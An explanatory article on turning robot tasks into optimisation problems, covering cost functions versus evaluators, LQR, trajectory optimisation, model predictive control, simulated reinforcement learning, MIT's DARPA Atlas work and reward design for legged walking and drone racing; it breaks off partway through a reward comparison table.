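# Why robot tasks are easier to automate once a cost function exists, and why real tasks resist being written as one

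## What does it mean to turn a robot task into an optimisation problem?

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system over time so that some quantity, such as fuel use or error, stays as small as possible. To automate a robot task this way, an engineer writes a formula for how bad any movement is and describes how the robot responds to commands. A computer then searches for the commands that keep that number low, so the engineer doesn't have to program the movement itself. Much of robot learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, uses the same kind of formula.

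Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The *state* is everything about the arm and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and tilt of the cup, how full it is, and where the shelf is. An *action* is a command the robot can give at one moment, which here is a set of motor torques. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, including how the arm swings and how the cup slips between the fingers. An *attempt* is one run at the task from start to finish, which papers also call an episode, rollout or trajectory. Long tasks can often be split at *subgoals*, which are intermediate conditions such as "the fingers hold the cup" or "the cup is above the shelf".

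The *cost function* is a formula that gives each state and action a number to keep low. For the cup it might add up the squared distance between the cup and its place on the shelf at the end, a penalty for tilt, and a small charge for torque at every moment along the way. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of course notes from MIT, gives the general problem. Cut into N short time steps, it reads:

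$$\min_{u[0],\dots,u[N-1]} \; \ell_f(x[N]) + \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \ell(x[n],u[n])$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x[n+1] = f(x[n],u[n]), \quad x[0] = x_0$$

Here x[n] is the state at step n, u[n] is the action, x₀ is the starting state, and f is the dynamics. The running cost ℓ applies to each step, and the terminal cost ℓ_f applies to the final state. The problem can also include constraints. Tedrake's examples are collision avoidance, where the distance between the robot and the obstacles has to stay positive, and limits on the motor commands. An optimiser will accept a small increase in one cost term for a larger reduction in another, so if contact is only a cost term, it may let the arm brush the shelf when that shortens the path enough. A constraint rules out the contact however much it would shorten the path.

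The solution is a list of actions for one starting state. Put the cup ten centimetres further left and the list is worthless. A robot that has to cope with such changes needs a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action from what the robot observes. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, set out the matching problem, which is to find the policy π that maximises the expected value of

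$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))$$

R is a *reward*, which is a cost with its sign reversed, s is the state, as before, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The new symbol, b, is the robot's belief, a probability distribution over possible states that it updates from past actions and sensor readings. The robot needs a belief because it seldom observes the state directly. If the sensors delivered the full state without noise, as they can in a simulator, observation and state would be the same and the problem would reduce to a simpler one.

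### Guiding the search and judging the result

A cost function guides the search for a movement. An *evaluator* is software that judges, from the available evidence, whether or how well an attempt fulfilled the task. People often use one word for both, but a formula that works for one can fail for the other. Suppose the cost is 0 when the cup stands on the shelf and 1 otherwise. This is fine for judging success but nearly useless for guiding the search, because almost every movement has a cost of 1, including those that came close. The squared distance between the cup and its target does distinguish near misses from larger ones, but it can be tiny even when the task fails. For example, if the target is near the shelf's edge, a cup released two centimetres short of it has an almost perfect cost at that moment but falls to the floor.

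In a simulator, the gap between the cost and the evaluator is easy to close. The simulator stores the true position of every object, so a few lines of code can check that the cup is inside the shelf's outline, upright, and no longer in the gripper. The cost and the evaluator use the same variables, and with a sensible threshold one formula can serve as both. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, labels this kind of true/false check on the final state "simulation only". But a check with access to the true state can still be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the failed attempts by a robot-programming system called OpenRUA involved a success condition missing from the instruction, or a check that contradicted the instruction.

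A physical robot has no such variable to read. Its software must infer where the cup is from camera images, joint angles and perhaps motor currents. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) notes that experiments on real robots typically rely instead on human operators to count successes and failures, which is tedious and introduces bias. For its simulated trials, the same study computes success from the simulator's state. Laboratories can recover part of the state with extra equipment. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives as examples a motion-capture system that tracks objects and a sensor attached to a door the robot has to open. A pressure pad on the shelf could detect the cup, but the evaluator would then work only for that shelf.

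In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) tested a simple rule for scoring a robot's attempts at a task. A scripted two-armed robot in a simulator tried to hand over a cube or insert a peg, and the rule flagged attempts as successes using only readings from the robot's joints. Bedi then checked the flagged attempts against the simulator's state. Of 500 flagged successes per task, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%) had in fact failed. A failed attempt that is scored as a success is called a *false success*. These rates are a poor guide to how often false successes happen in practice, because Bedi deliberately shifted the objects and varied their friction to produce failures. But they do show that the joint readings can look like those of an ordinary, complete movement while the peg sits outside its socket.

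### Two claims and their history

The case for treating robot automation as optimisation comes down to two claims, and either could be true without the other:

1. Once someone has supplied a cost function, a set of possible actions and the dynamics, the rest is computation.
2. For real tasks, the part still missing is the software judge.

The idea behind the first claim predates robot learning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, tried to clarify what a "problem" is in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, written in 1952 and published in 1956. He called a problem well defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms a correct one in a finite number of steps. A machine can then try candidates until one passes. McCarthy compared this method in its raw form to looking for a proof by going through all possible English essays,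 and wrote that the trouble with such methods is that "they have no concept of partial success". In a *Commentary* on the paper, McCarthy (1982) recalled that the idea had not seemed promising even at the time. He had also warned in the paper that some worthwhile problems are not well defined, for instance where more or less satisfactory answers exist and nobody can decide in reasonable time whether a given one could be better. Tidying a kitchen looks like a problem of that kind.

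Marvin Minsky adopted the definition in 1961. "In one sense all such problems are trivial", Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, because blind search finds any solution that exists. But the search can take far too long. A full search of checkers involves about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and one of chess about 10¹²⁰. Minsky's remedy was a numerical "success function" that a program tries to increase in small steps, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. Minsky also saw that this fails on hard problems, where a small change usually either leaves the score the same or changes it enormously. Where the score stays the same, the search has nothing to guide it, as with the all-or-nothing cost for the cup. A device that can only pick the better of two trials gives a direction for progress without defining a goal.

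For a robot, the candidate solution is a movement, so applying McCarthy's finite test means carrying out the movement, in a simulator or in the room, and then judging what happened. This takes little effort in a simulator, but in the room it may break a cup.

The modern argument that a cost function makes robot tasks easier to automate comes from optimal control. In *What makes control hard?*, a set of undated lecture slides, Todorov tells engineers to specify goals with "intuitive cost functions" and let numerical optimisation work out the details of the movement. The example is a simulated humanoid whose cost function includes little more than terms for moving the centre of mass forward and keeping motor commands small. Erez and Todorov describe the same division of labour in *Trajectory optimization for domains with contacts using inverse dynamics*, and their program found a running gait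 for a simulated humanoid in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. As the title of the slides suggests, Todorov does not think a good cost function makes every control problem easy.

The first claim also assumes that someone has supplied the dynamics, which for the cup include a model of how fingertips grip glazed pottery. Aljalbout and colleagues state that there are no perfect simulators. Friction varies with speed, materials deform, and a drop in battery voltage lowers the torque a motor can deliver. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the model, then fail on the real machine. The first claim is therefore safest when read as a claim about simulators.

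*The bottleneck in robot programming* (2022), a short, unsigned blog post, makes the second claim most bluntly. It starts from a robot arm or a model car that a person already steers by remote control. Since the machine can evidently do the job, the post argues, what is missing is a number for how well it is doing, such as a cost that is high when the car hits an obstacle and low while it stays in its lane. The post calls the missing software a "virtual referee" and holds that its absence is what prevents automation. It offers no experiment, and its argument overlooks that the person also sees where the obstacle is and decides which way to steer. Removing the person therefore removes the perception and the policy along with the referee. The post also doesn't distinguish between a cost that guides a search and an evaluator that judges a result. Still, it draws attention to the cost function,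 which the optimal-control literature tends to take as given.

### Resettable, efficient, rewardable

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made a broader version of the argument. Early computers automated tasks that people could specify as step-by-step rules. Neural networks, he argues, automate tasks whose results software can verify, because a network can practise them. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process scores each attempt). Karpathy's examples are mathematics, code and puzzles, and the post does not discuss robots. A task with a simulated cup meets all three conditions, but each is harder to meet with a real cup.

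A simulated cup can be reset by restoring some saved numbers, but somebody has to put a real one back on the table, or sweep it up and fetch another. Practice on hardware changes the conditions for later attempts, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) observes, and restoring a usable starting state may take a person or a separately trained reset policy. Resets also need checking because, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), an unnoticed failure lets the next attempt begin from an unintended state and enter the training data under the wrong label. Automated reset routines can help. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents (language models that write and run their own programs) build these routines for physical robots using depth-camera images, joint readings and the torque on the gripper's motor, which substitutes for a sense of touch. The agents' target was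 50 successes in a row.

If an attempt takes half a minute and putting the cup back takes another half, one real arm makes 60 attempts an hour. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. A thousand simulated arms moving at real speed, with instant resets, would make 120,000 attempts in the same hour. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) considers wear on the machine and the attention of the people nearby as well as time, and points out that earlier methods for choosing what a robot should practise counted only attempts.

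The reward condition serves as the evaluator. Li and colleagues point out that software usually comes with tests for whether a program works, while a robot instruction like "put the moka pot on the stove" does not. Someone has to decide whether the pot must be upright, how close to the centre of the burner is close enough, and what a camera would have to show to confirm success. Wan and colleagues add that a robot often needs this evaluation before the task is over, since a single wrong action can ruin the attempt or damage the hardware.

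The second claim singles out this last condition as *the* missing part, and there is some evidence against giving it sole billing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, set coding agents hard tasks on simulated robots. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the full simulator state and reset at will, and 30% of the same tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and, by default, no resets. Further runs separated the ingredients:

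| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |

Resets helped the agent more than exact knowledge of where everything was. In two thirds of the successes with resets, the agent had started from a saved state, so it could retry the hard part without repeating the rest. In all of these runs, a program with access to the simulator graded the result by the same success rule. Even with this reliable grading, the agent limited to its sensors failed most of the tasks. These are single attempts by one agent, in simulation, on tasks chosen to be hard, and a policy trained over millions of attempts might depend on the grading far more. Wang and colleagues see grading as the obstacle to the next step, writing that their sensor-only interface could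 run on physical robots "once there is a way to grade the outcome".

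## How does a computer find the movements once the cost is written?

Engineers have four standard ways to get from a cost function to a movement: the linear-quadratic regulator, trajectory optimisation, model predictive control, and reinforcement learning in a simulator. The regulator gives the strongest guarantee but needs the most restrictive description of the robot, while reinforcement learning needs little more than a simulator but guarantees almost nothing. Lee's (2026) Yonsei University course notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, treat optimal control and reinforcement learning as two perspectives on the same kind of problem. They share the idea of a *value function*, which gives the lowest total cost the robot can achieve from each state. A robot with an exact value function could choose every command by looking just one step ahead.

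### The linear-quadratic regulator

The regulator applies when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Linear dynamics mean that doubling both the state and the command doubles the next state. A quadratic cost is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. A simple example is a gripper on a straight rail. If x is its distance from the target in centimetres and u is the distance it moves in one step, the next state is x' = x + u. The cost is the sum, over all steps, of x² + r·u², where r is the weight on movement relative to error.

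Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, finds the best commands by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the lowest cost from the next step onwards is p times the square of the next error. The lowest cost from the current step is then

$$V(x) = \min_u \left[\, x^2 + r u^2 + p\,(x+u)^2 \,\right]$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to u, which is 2ru + 2p(x + u), equals zero. Solving for u gives

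$$u = -Kx, \qquad K = \frac{p}{r+p}$$

Putting this command back into the formula produces another multiple of x², with a new multiplier:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 1 + p - \frac{p^2}{r+p}$$

This is the Riccati equation for the gripper. At the end of the movement p is 1, because only the remaining error counts. With r = 1, applying the equation again and again gives 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618, and after that p barely changes. Once it has settled, p_new equals p, which leaves p² = p + r. Therefore

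$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4r}}{2}, \qquad K = \frac{p}{r+p} = \frac{p}{p^2} = \frac{1}{p}$$

For r = 1, p is about 1.618 and K about 0.62, so each step removes 62% of the remaining error. For r = 100, p is about 10.5 and K about 0.095, so each step removes less than a tenth. Starting 10 cm from the target, the two policies behave like this:

| | Policy for r = 1 | Policy for r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First move | 6.2 cm | 0.95 cm |
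| Error after five steps | 0.08 cm | 6.1 cm |
| Steps until the error is below 1 mm | 5 | 47 |
| Total cost, counted with r = 1 | 162 | 557 |
| Total cost, counted with r = 100 | 4,589 | 1,051 |

Each policy is provably the best for its own cost and performs badly under the other. The quick policy would suit a gripper carrying a bolt, but it would probably spill a full cup of coffee. The mathematics doesn't determine which r to use, so a person has to judge what counts as good movement. Lall shows the best achievable trade-offs as a curve, with total effort on one axis and total error on the other. Raising r, the penalty on movement, from zero towards infinity traces out the curve.

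Real machines have many state variables, so matrices replace the single numbers, but the backward calculation is the same. Its computing time grows linearly with the number of steps and with the cube of the number of state variables, which is modest by robotics standards.

Chen and Tomizuka's *Discrete-time Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* gives the conditions under which the regulator is certain to bring the error to zero. The commands must be able to influence every part of the state that would not die away by itself, and each such part must affect the cost. The paper also gives a safety margin for systems with a single command. In the gripper example with r = 1, its formula guarantees stability as long as the motor delivers between 62% and 262% of the commanded movement.

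Chen and Tomizuka also show what happens when the cost penalizes commands but leaves out error. In their example, the next state is 2x + u, so the error doubles at every step unless a command counters it. The Riccati equation still converges, but the optimal command is zero, so the error grows without limit.

### Trajectory optimisation

A robot arm's dynamics are not linear. The torque needed to hold the arm steady depends on its angle, and a cup that slips behaves very differently from one that stays put. Trajectory optimisation handles this by searching for one good list of commands from one starting state, as in the general problem introduced earlier. Lee stacks all the commands into a single vector, which has 700 entries for an arm with seven joints that receives 50 commands a second for two seconds.

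One common way to search is to guess the commands, simulate the movement, work out how each command affected the total cost, and adjust them all at once. Suppose the gripper starts 10 cm from the target and gets two commands, with r = 1 and a final error of x adding x² to the cost. If the first guess is no movement at all, the error stays at 10 and the cost is 300. The search then works backwards from the final state. Increasing the final error would raise the cost at a rate of 20 per cm. Increasing the middle error would raise it at 40 per cm, because the final error would grow too. The first command therefore affects the cost twice as strongly as the second. Changing each command by a tenth of its rate, in the direction that lowers the cost, gives moves of 4 cm and 2 cm and a cost of 172. Further rounds approach the optimum, where the moves are 6 cm and 2 cm and the cost is 160.

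Tedrake points out that this backward pass is the backpropagation algorithm used to train neural networks. One forward simulation and one backward pass give the effect of every command on the cost, however many commands there are. But the method needs usable derivatives of the dynamics, which can be a problem when a robot makes and breaks contact.

Long movements are also difficult because a small change to an early action can greatly change later states, according to *14.7 Gradient-Based Trajectory Optimization*, a textbook section. If an error doubles at each step, a millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. One remedy is to cut the trajectory into segments and optimise them together, with constraints that force their ends to meet. Another, which Tedrake calls direct transcription, treats the states as unknowns alongside the commands and imposes the dynamics as constraints. The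 engineer can then supply a rough guess of the path as well as of the commands. In Tedrake's examples of swinging up a two-link pendulum and a pole on a cart, the solver needed such a guess, and a straight line from start to goal was good enough.

The method's guarantees depend on whether the problem is *convex*. In a convex problem, any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted, and its cost is no higher than the same weighted average of their costs. A search that keeps lowering the cost therefore can't get stuck at a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A problem with linear dynamics, linear constraints and a linear or suitable quadratic cost is convex, and Tedrake writes that solvers reliably find the global optimum even at large scale. An obstacle is enough to make the problem non-convex, because a vehicle can pass a pillar on the left or on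 the right, but the average of those two plans runs into the pillar.

For nonconvex problems, the guarantee is much weaker. The solver may return a *local minimum*, a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. It may also report that no solution exists, and Tedrake warns that the engineer can't tell whether this is true or the solver is just stuck. Lall's slides describe a method that repeatedly approximates a nonlinear problem as a linear-quadratic one and "sometimes converges, sometimes to the globally optimal" solution.

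Engineers can then help the solver by supplying a better first guess, or by adding terms to the cost and adjusting the weights until the movement looks right. Tedrake calls the second approach a slippery slope and tries to avoid it. Changing the cost this way also makes its meaning less clear, because some of its terms are there only to help the solver and don't describe the task.

A finished plan is a list of commands, and a robot that executes them without correcting for errors will drift off the planned path. Close to that path the dynamics are approximately linear, so an engineer can treat the deviation from the plan as the error x and use the regulator again, with gains that change over time, to reduce it. Tedrake's group combined planning and feedback in this way to land a foam glider on a perch.

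### Model predictive control

If the computer can optimise a trajectory fast enough, it can keep doing so while the robot moves. This is model predictive control, and Tedrake gives the recipe in four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Optimise a trajectory from that state.
3. Execute its first action.
4. Let the robot move for one step, then repeat.

If someone nudges the arm while it carries the cup, the old plan becomes wrong, but the next measurement includes the nudge and the next plan starts from there. Replanning this way works as a policy, even though nobody writes one down. However, the computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and its predictions are useful only if the measured state and the model are accurate enough.

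The plans usually cover only a limited number of steps, the *horizon*, which moves forward with the robot. If a vehicle plans two seconds ahead but needs three seconds to stop, then by the time a wall comes within its horizon, every possible plan ends in the wall. The simplest protection is to require each plan to end at a point where the robot can remain at rest. Once the robot has found one such plan, at the next step it can use the rest of that plan and add "stay put" at the end. A permitted plan therefore always exists, and the solver can look for one with a lower cost. With a suitable cost, this requirement also guarantees stability. The simple version of the argument assumes that the model is exact, but Tedrake notes that researchers have extended it to cover modelling errors and disturbances.

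A sampling version replaces the solver with a large number of guesses. Its best-known form is model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. *LLA-MPPI* (2026), which applies it to legged robots, shows what one planning step involves. The planner keeps a current best sequence of commands and makes many altered copies by adding random noise. It starts every copy from the measured state, runs it forward in a physics simulator and totals its cost. As *RGB* (2026) explains in a review of the standard method, the new plan is a weighted average of the alterations, in which cheaper runs count exponentially more. In symbols,

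$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \sum_i w_i\,\delta u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-S_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{-S_j/\lambda}}$$

where δu_i is the alteration in copy i, S_i is its simulated cost, and λ sets how strongly the average favours cheap plans. With λ = 1, three copies costing 10, 11 and 14 would receive weights of 72%, 27% and 1%. With λ = 10 the weights would be much closer to equal, so λ is one more number that somebody has to choose.

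An even simpler method, predictive sampling, tries random changes to a plan and keeps the best one. *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that it competes well with more elaborate methods. The paper also describes an earlier MPPI controller for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, which simulated 10,000 plans of 12 steps each in under 20 milliseconds, or at least six million simulated steps per second. Its designers had made the search easier by fixing the rhythm of the gait in advance.

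Random guessing gets harder as the number of choices grows, so the planners usually don't vary every command separately. *LLA-MPPI* varies a few control points and draws a smooth curve through them. For a robot with 12 joints and a plan of 50 steps, four control points per joint would leave 48 numbers to vary instead of 600. Using smooth curves rules out jerky plans, including any that might have worked.

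Sampling needs no derivatives, so sudden contacts cause it less trouble. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) describes it as a middle ground between derivative-based predictive control and reinforcement learning. Derivative-based control needs so much computation while the robot is moving that it struggles to include whole-body dynamics and collision constraints. Reinforcement learning does its computation beforehand, but it has to train a policy first. Sampling avoids the training and can still use parallel simulation. But it can't guarantee that any sample is close to the best plan, and its simulated costs are only as accurate as the simulator. *LLA-MPPI* tries to reduce simulator error by letting the planner switch between candidate physical models of the robot as it moves, while keeping the form of the cost fixed.

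### Reinforcement learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to increase a policy's total reward. When the training runs in a simulator, the heavy computation happens before the robot moves. At run time, the trained policy, usually a neural network, turns each observation into a command without searching for a plan.

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk at a commanded speed and direction. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot ran at the same time on one graphics card. At every step, each copy gave the policy its observation, carried out the resulting action and received a reward. The program stored what had happened and used it to train a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. In outline, the training pushes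 this estimate towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx R(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where s' is the next state and π is the policy. The program then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly, collects new experience and repeats the cycle. The critic does the same job as p·x² in the gripper example. For the gripper, a single number p describes the whole value function. For a humanoid on rough ground nobody has such a formula, so the network has to approximate one from experience.

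Seo and colleagues used two algorithms, FastSAC and FastTD3, that train on stored data many times. PPO, the usual algorithm for this kind of work, discards its data after each round of updates. Reusing data matters because simulating rough ground is slow, and the learning program would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for new data.

Their reward had fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs often had more than 20. The main terms rewarded the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. Others dealt with the height of the swinging foot, the angle of the feet, keeping the torso upright, holding a normal posture, keeping commands smooth and not having fallen. Several of these are *shaping rewards*, which are given for behaviour thought to lead to success rather than for success itself. An attempt ended if anything other than a foot touched the ground. The penalties started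 small and grew as the robot learned to stay up longer.

The simulator also varied masses, friction and motor response, delayed some actions, and pushed the robot every few seconds. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work on a real robot whose exact properties nobody knows. Seo and colleagues set the commanded speed to zero in a fifth of the draws so that the robot would learn to stand still instead of stepping on the spot. Policies learned to walk in 15 minutes in this setup, and the team ran trained policies on two types of real humanoid robot.

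Even the discount factor γ depended on the task. A value of 0.97 worked well for walking, and 0.99 for imitating whole-body human movements such as a dance. A reward 100 steps in the future counts for about 5% of its full value at 0.97 and about 37% at 0.99.

None of this comes with a guarantee like the regulator's, and the training may settle on a poor policy or never settle. A straightforward earlier version of FastSAC was unstable on humanoids, and Seo and colleagues stabilised it by tuning the networks, the amount of random exploration and other settings. They describe the wider process as a cycle in which engineers train a policy in simulation, try it on hardware, find and correct the simulator's errors, and train again. The fifteen-minute training time is valuable mainly because engineers have to repeat this cycle many times.

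Tedrake, whose doctoral research was on reinforcement learning for a two-legged robot, still believes in it, but "not with the complete faith of my youth". He says the equations of mechanics have a lot of known structure, and an algorithm that ignores it wastes data and is less robust. The methods can also be combined. *RGB* uses a learned policy to guide where an MPPI planner samples, and the planner then tests those samples against the model.

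### The arithmetic of subgoals

An all-or-nothing cost gives every failed attempt the same score, so it can't guide a search toward success. Suppose a task takes ten choices in a row, with four possible actions each time, and only one sequence works. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and a search may have to try every one.

Now suppose software can confirm that the first five choices were right. Finding them takes at most 4⁵ = 1,024 tries, and finding the other five takes at most another 1,024, for a total of 2,048, about one five-hundredth of the original number. With a check after every choice, the total would be 40. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves more generally that, under stated assumptions, breaking a problem into levels can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

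The calculation for the halfway check assumes that the software recognises the subgoal correctly. If it also accepts 5% of the 1,023 wrong first halves, about 51 pass, and each leads to another 1,024 tries that can't succeed. The worst case rises from 2,048 tries to about 54,000. That is still far fewer than a million, but the 5% error rate removes most of the check's benefit.

The search must also be able to restart from the subgoal, as it can in a simulator. A physical robot may have to repeat the first five actions every time, and if those work only half the time, the search for the remaining actions takes twice as many attempts. Finally, success must be reachable from the subgoal. Even a sensible subgoal like "the fingers hold the cup" doesn't guarantee this, because a hand wrapped around the base of the cup satisfies it but can't set the cup down.

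### MIT's robot in the DARPA Robotics Challenge

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency opened in October 2012, robots had to do the kind of work a nuclear accident might require: drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, cross rough ground and climb stairs. Human operators could help over a deliberately poor network connection. MIT's team used Atlas, a humanoid weighing about 180 kilograms. In a recorded lecture, Tedrake says the team's overall approach was to formulate everything as an optimisation problem.

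The simplest part was *inverse kinematics*, which means finding joint angles that put the hand in a desired place. Many postures usually will, so the team asked for the one closest to a comfortable posture. With q for the joint angles, a basic version is

$$\min_q \; \|q - q_{\text{comfortable}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{hand}(q) = \text{target}$$

The team then added constraints. The robot's centre of mass had to stay above the area its feet supported, the object had to be visible to the sensors, the palm had to meet the table at the right angle, and no part of the body could hit anything. The car was too small for Atlas to fit behind the steering wheel, so the team used these tools to explore possible postures and found a way for it to drive from the passenger seat with one foot stretched across the console.

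Adding the robot's dynamics as another constraint turned the posture problem into a trajectory optimisation problem. Planning every joint at once would have been too slow, so the program first planned the movement of the centre of mass, the angular momentum and the forces at the contacts. It then calculated the joint movements in a second pass.

Walking also involves discrete choices, such as which foot to move first and which cinder block to step on. The operator marked safe areas with a mouse, an algorithm fitted regions to them, and a solver chose the footsteps and the body's movement together. When the team removed a block from the route, the planner could turn the robot around and take a different way, where a planner looking only a few steps ahead would have got stuck. Finding the largest possible safe region among obstacles is computationally intractable in general, so the team used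 a fast method that finds a fairly large one. A separate, lower-level optimisation kept the robot balanced, and the computer solved it a thousand times a second.

The computing was fast enough that it rarely delayed the robot. According to Tedrake, the robot mostly waited for sensor data, either for its spinning laser to complete a scan or for the network to deliver the result. People did much of the perception. An operator clicked on a cluster of laser points to indicate a plank, and a local search then fitted a plank shape to the nearby points. The operator also saw a ghost image of the robot's next movement and could stop the movement if it looked wrong.

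On the first day of the finals, the operators switched on the balancing program as the robot was about to leave the car, but forgot to switch off the driving program, which kept controlling one ankle. Tedrake thinks the controller could have coped with that alone, but the robot's tailbone, which had no contact sensor, then touched the seat. This made the model of the dynamics badly wrong, as well as the estimate of the robot's position, which assumed the feet were on the ground. Atlas fell and broke its right arm. The team set the planners to use the left arm instead, which meant approaching doors and valves from the other side, and the robot completed every remaining task except the drill, which needed two hands. MIT ended the day in second place.

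The team applied this approach much less to grasping, partly because the contest didn't require much of it. They tried touch sensors and cameras on the hands, but these were too fragile or too difficult to use. The planner carefully moved the hand to the right place, and then the gripper closed without any feedback about whether it had caught the object, though it usually had.

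## Which robot skills have been automated this way, and what stays hard with the cost in hand?

Walking and drone racing are the clearest cases of robot skills learned from a reward that engineers wrote. For each skill, engineers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in a simulator, then ran the network on a real machine. These cases are a good test of the first claim, that the rest is computation once someone has supplied the cost, the actions and the dynamics.

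### Walking

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow a commanded speed and heading over slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot on one graphics card. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and under 20 for rough ground, where earlier policies had needed 12 to 120 hours. In those 20 minutes the copies carried out about 147 million commands. At 50 commands a second, one real robot would have to walk nonstop for 34 days to collect as much experience. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), nearly all current research on walking starts in simulation because real robots collect experience so slowly, wear down and need someone to reset them.

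The reward for ANYmal had nine terms:

| Term | Weight per second |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded forward and sideways speed | +1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | +0.5 |
| Keeping each foot in the air for more than half a second | +2 |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −4 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 |
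| Changes in the commanded joint positions, squared | −0.25 |
| Number of collisions, such as a knee hitting a step | −0.001 |

The weights differ so much partly because the terms have different units. A torque of 40 newton-metres squares to 1,600, so its penalty is only 0.032. For speed, the reward is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in metres per second. An error of 0.1 gives 96% of the full reward, an error of 0.5 gives 37%, and an error of 1 gives 2%.

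Only the first two terms describe the task. Most of the others make the movement smoother, and the term for time in the air is there because longer steps look better. Rudin and colleagues' policies always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the team adjusted the weights by trial and error until the movement was fit for the real robot. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the same reward didn't produce a walk until they added a term for standing on one foot.

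The 15-minute humanoid training that Seo and colleagues reported in 2025 needed less of this work. They included only the reward terms they couldn't do without, and used nearly the same set for two robots and three learning algorithms. They also trained a humanoid to reproduce recorded human movements, including lifting a box and a dance lasting more than two minutes. Nobody had to write a formula for dancing, because the reward mainly measures how closely the robot follows the recording.

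### Drone racing

Drone racing pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that raced three human champions over three laps of a seven-gate track. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time by half a second. Training the policy for 100 million simulated steps took 50 minutes on one workstation, and a shorter round of fine-tuning followed.

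The main term of Swift's reward is progress towards the next gate:

$$r_{\text{prog}} = \lambda\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

where d is the distance to the centre of the gate and λ is a weight. This isn't the quantity that decides a race, which is the time for three laps. A reward based on finishing time alone would give no signal until the drone could already fly through 21 gates in order. The progress term gives a signal at every step, but its connection to speed is indirect. Between one gate and the next the rewards add up to the distance covered towards the gate, so a slow drone eventually collects the same total as a fast one. Speed pays because each attempt ends after 1,500 steps, which leaves a fast drone time for more gates, and because later rewards count for less.

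The next landmark came in April 2025, when a drone from Delft University of Technology won a contest in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The organisers allowed one camera and an inertial sensor, but no outside tracking equipment. The drone reached about 100 km/h and beat three human world champions in a knockout. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose laboratory hosted early work on the controller, calls this an autonomous drone's first win over human champions in an international competition. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of the three humans in the heats they lost to the drone, or for either drone in the final, so staying in the air may have mattered as much as speed.

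The table compares the eight terms in MonoRace's reward with the four in Swift's. Swift's terms fill five rows because one covers both rotation and abrupt commands.

| What the reward measures | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the next gate | Reward | Reward, capped at a chosen speed |
| Passing a gate | – | Bonus |
| Crossing a gate off-centre | – | Penalty |
| Camera pointing at the next gate | Reward | Penalty if more than 60° off |
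| Fast rotation | Penalty | Penalty |
| Abrupt changes of command | Penalty | Penalty above a threshold |
| Low motor commands | – | Penalty, in one policy |
| Crashing | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |

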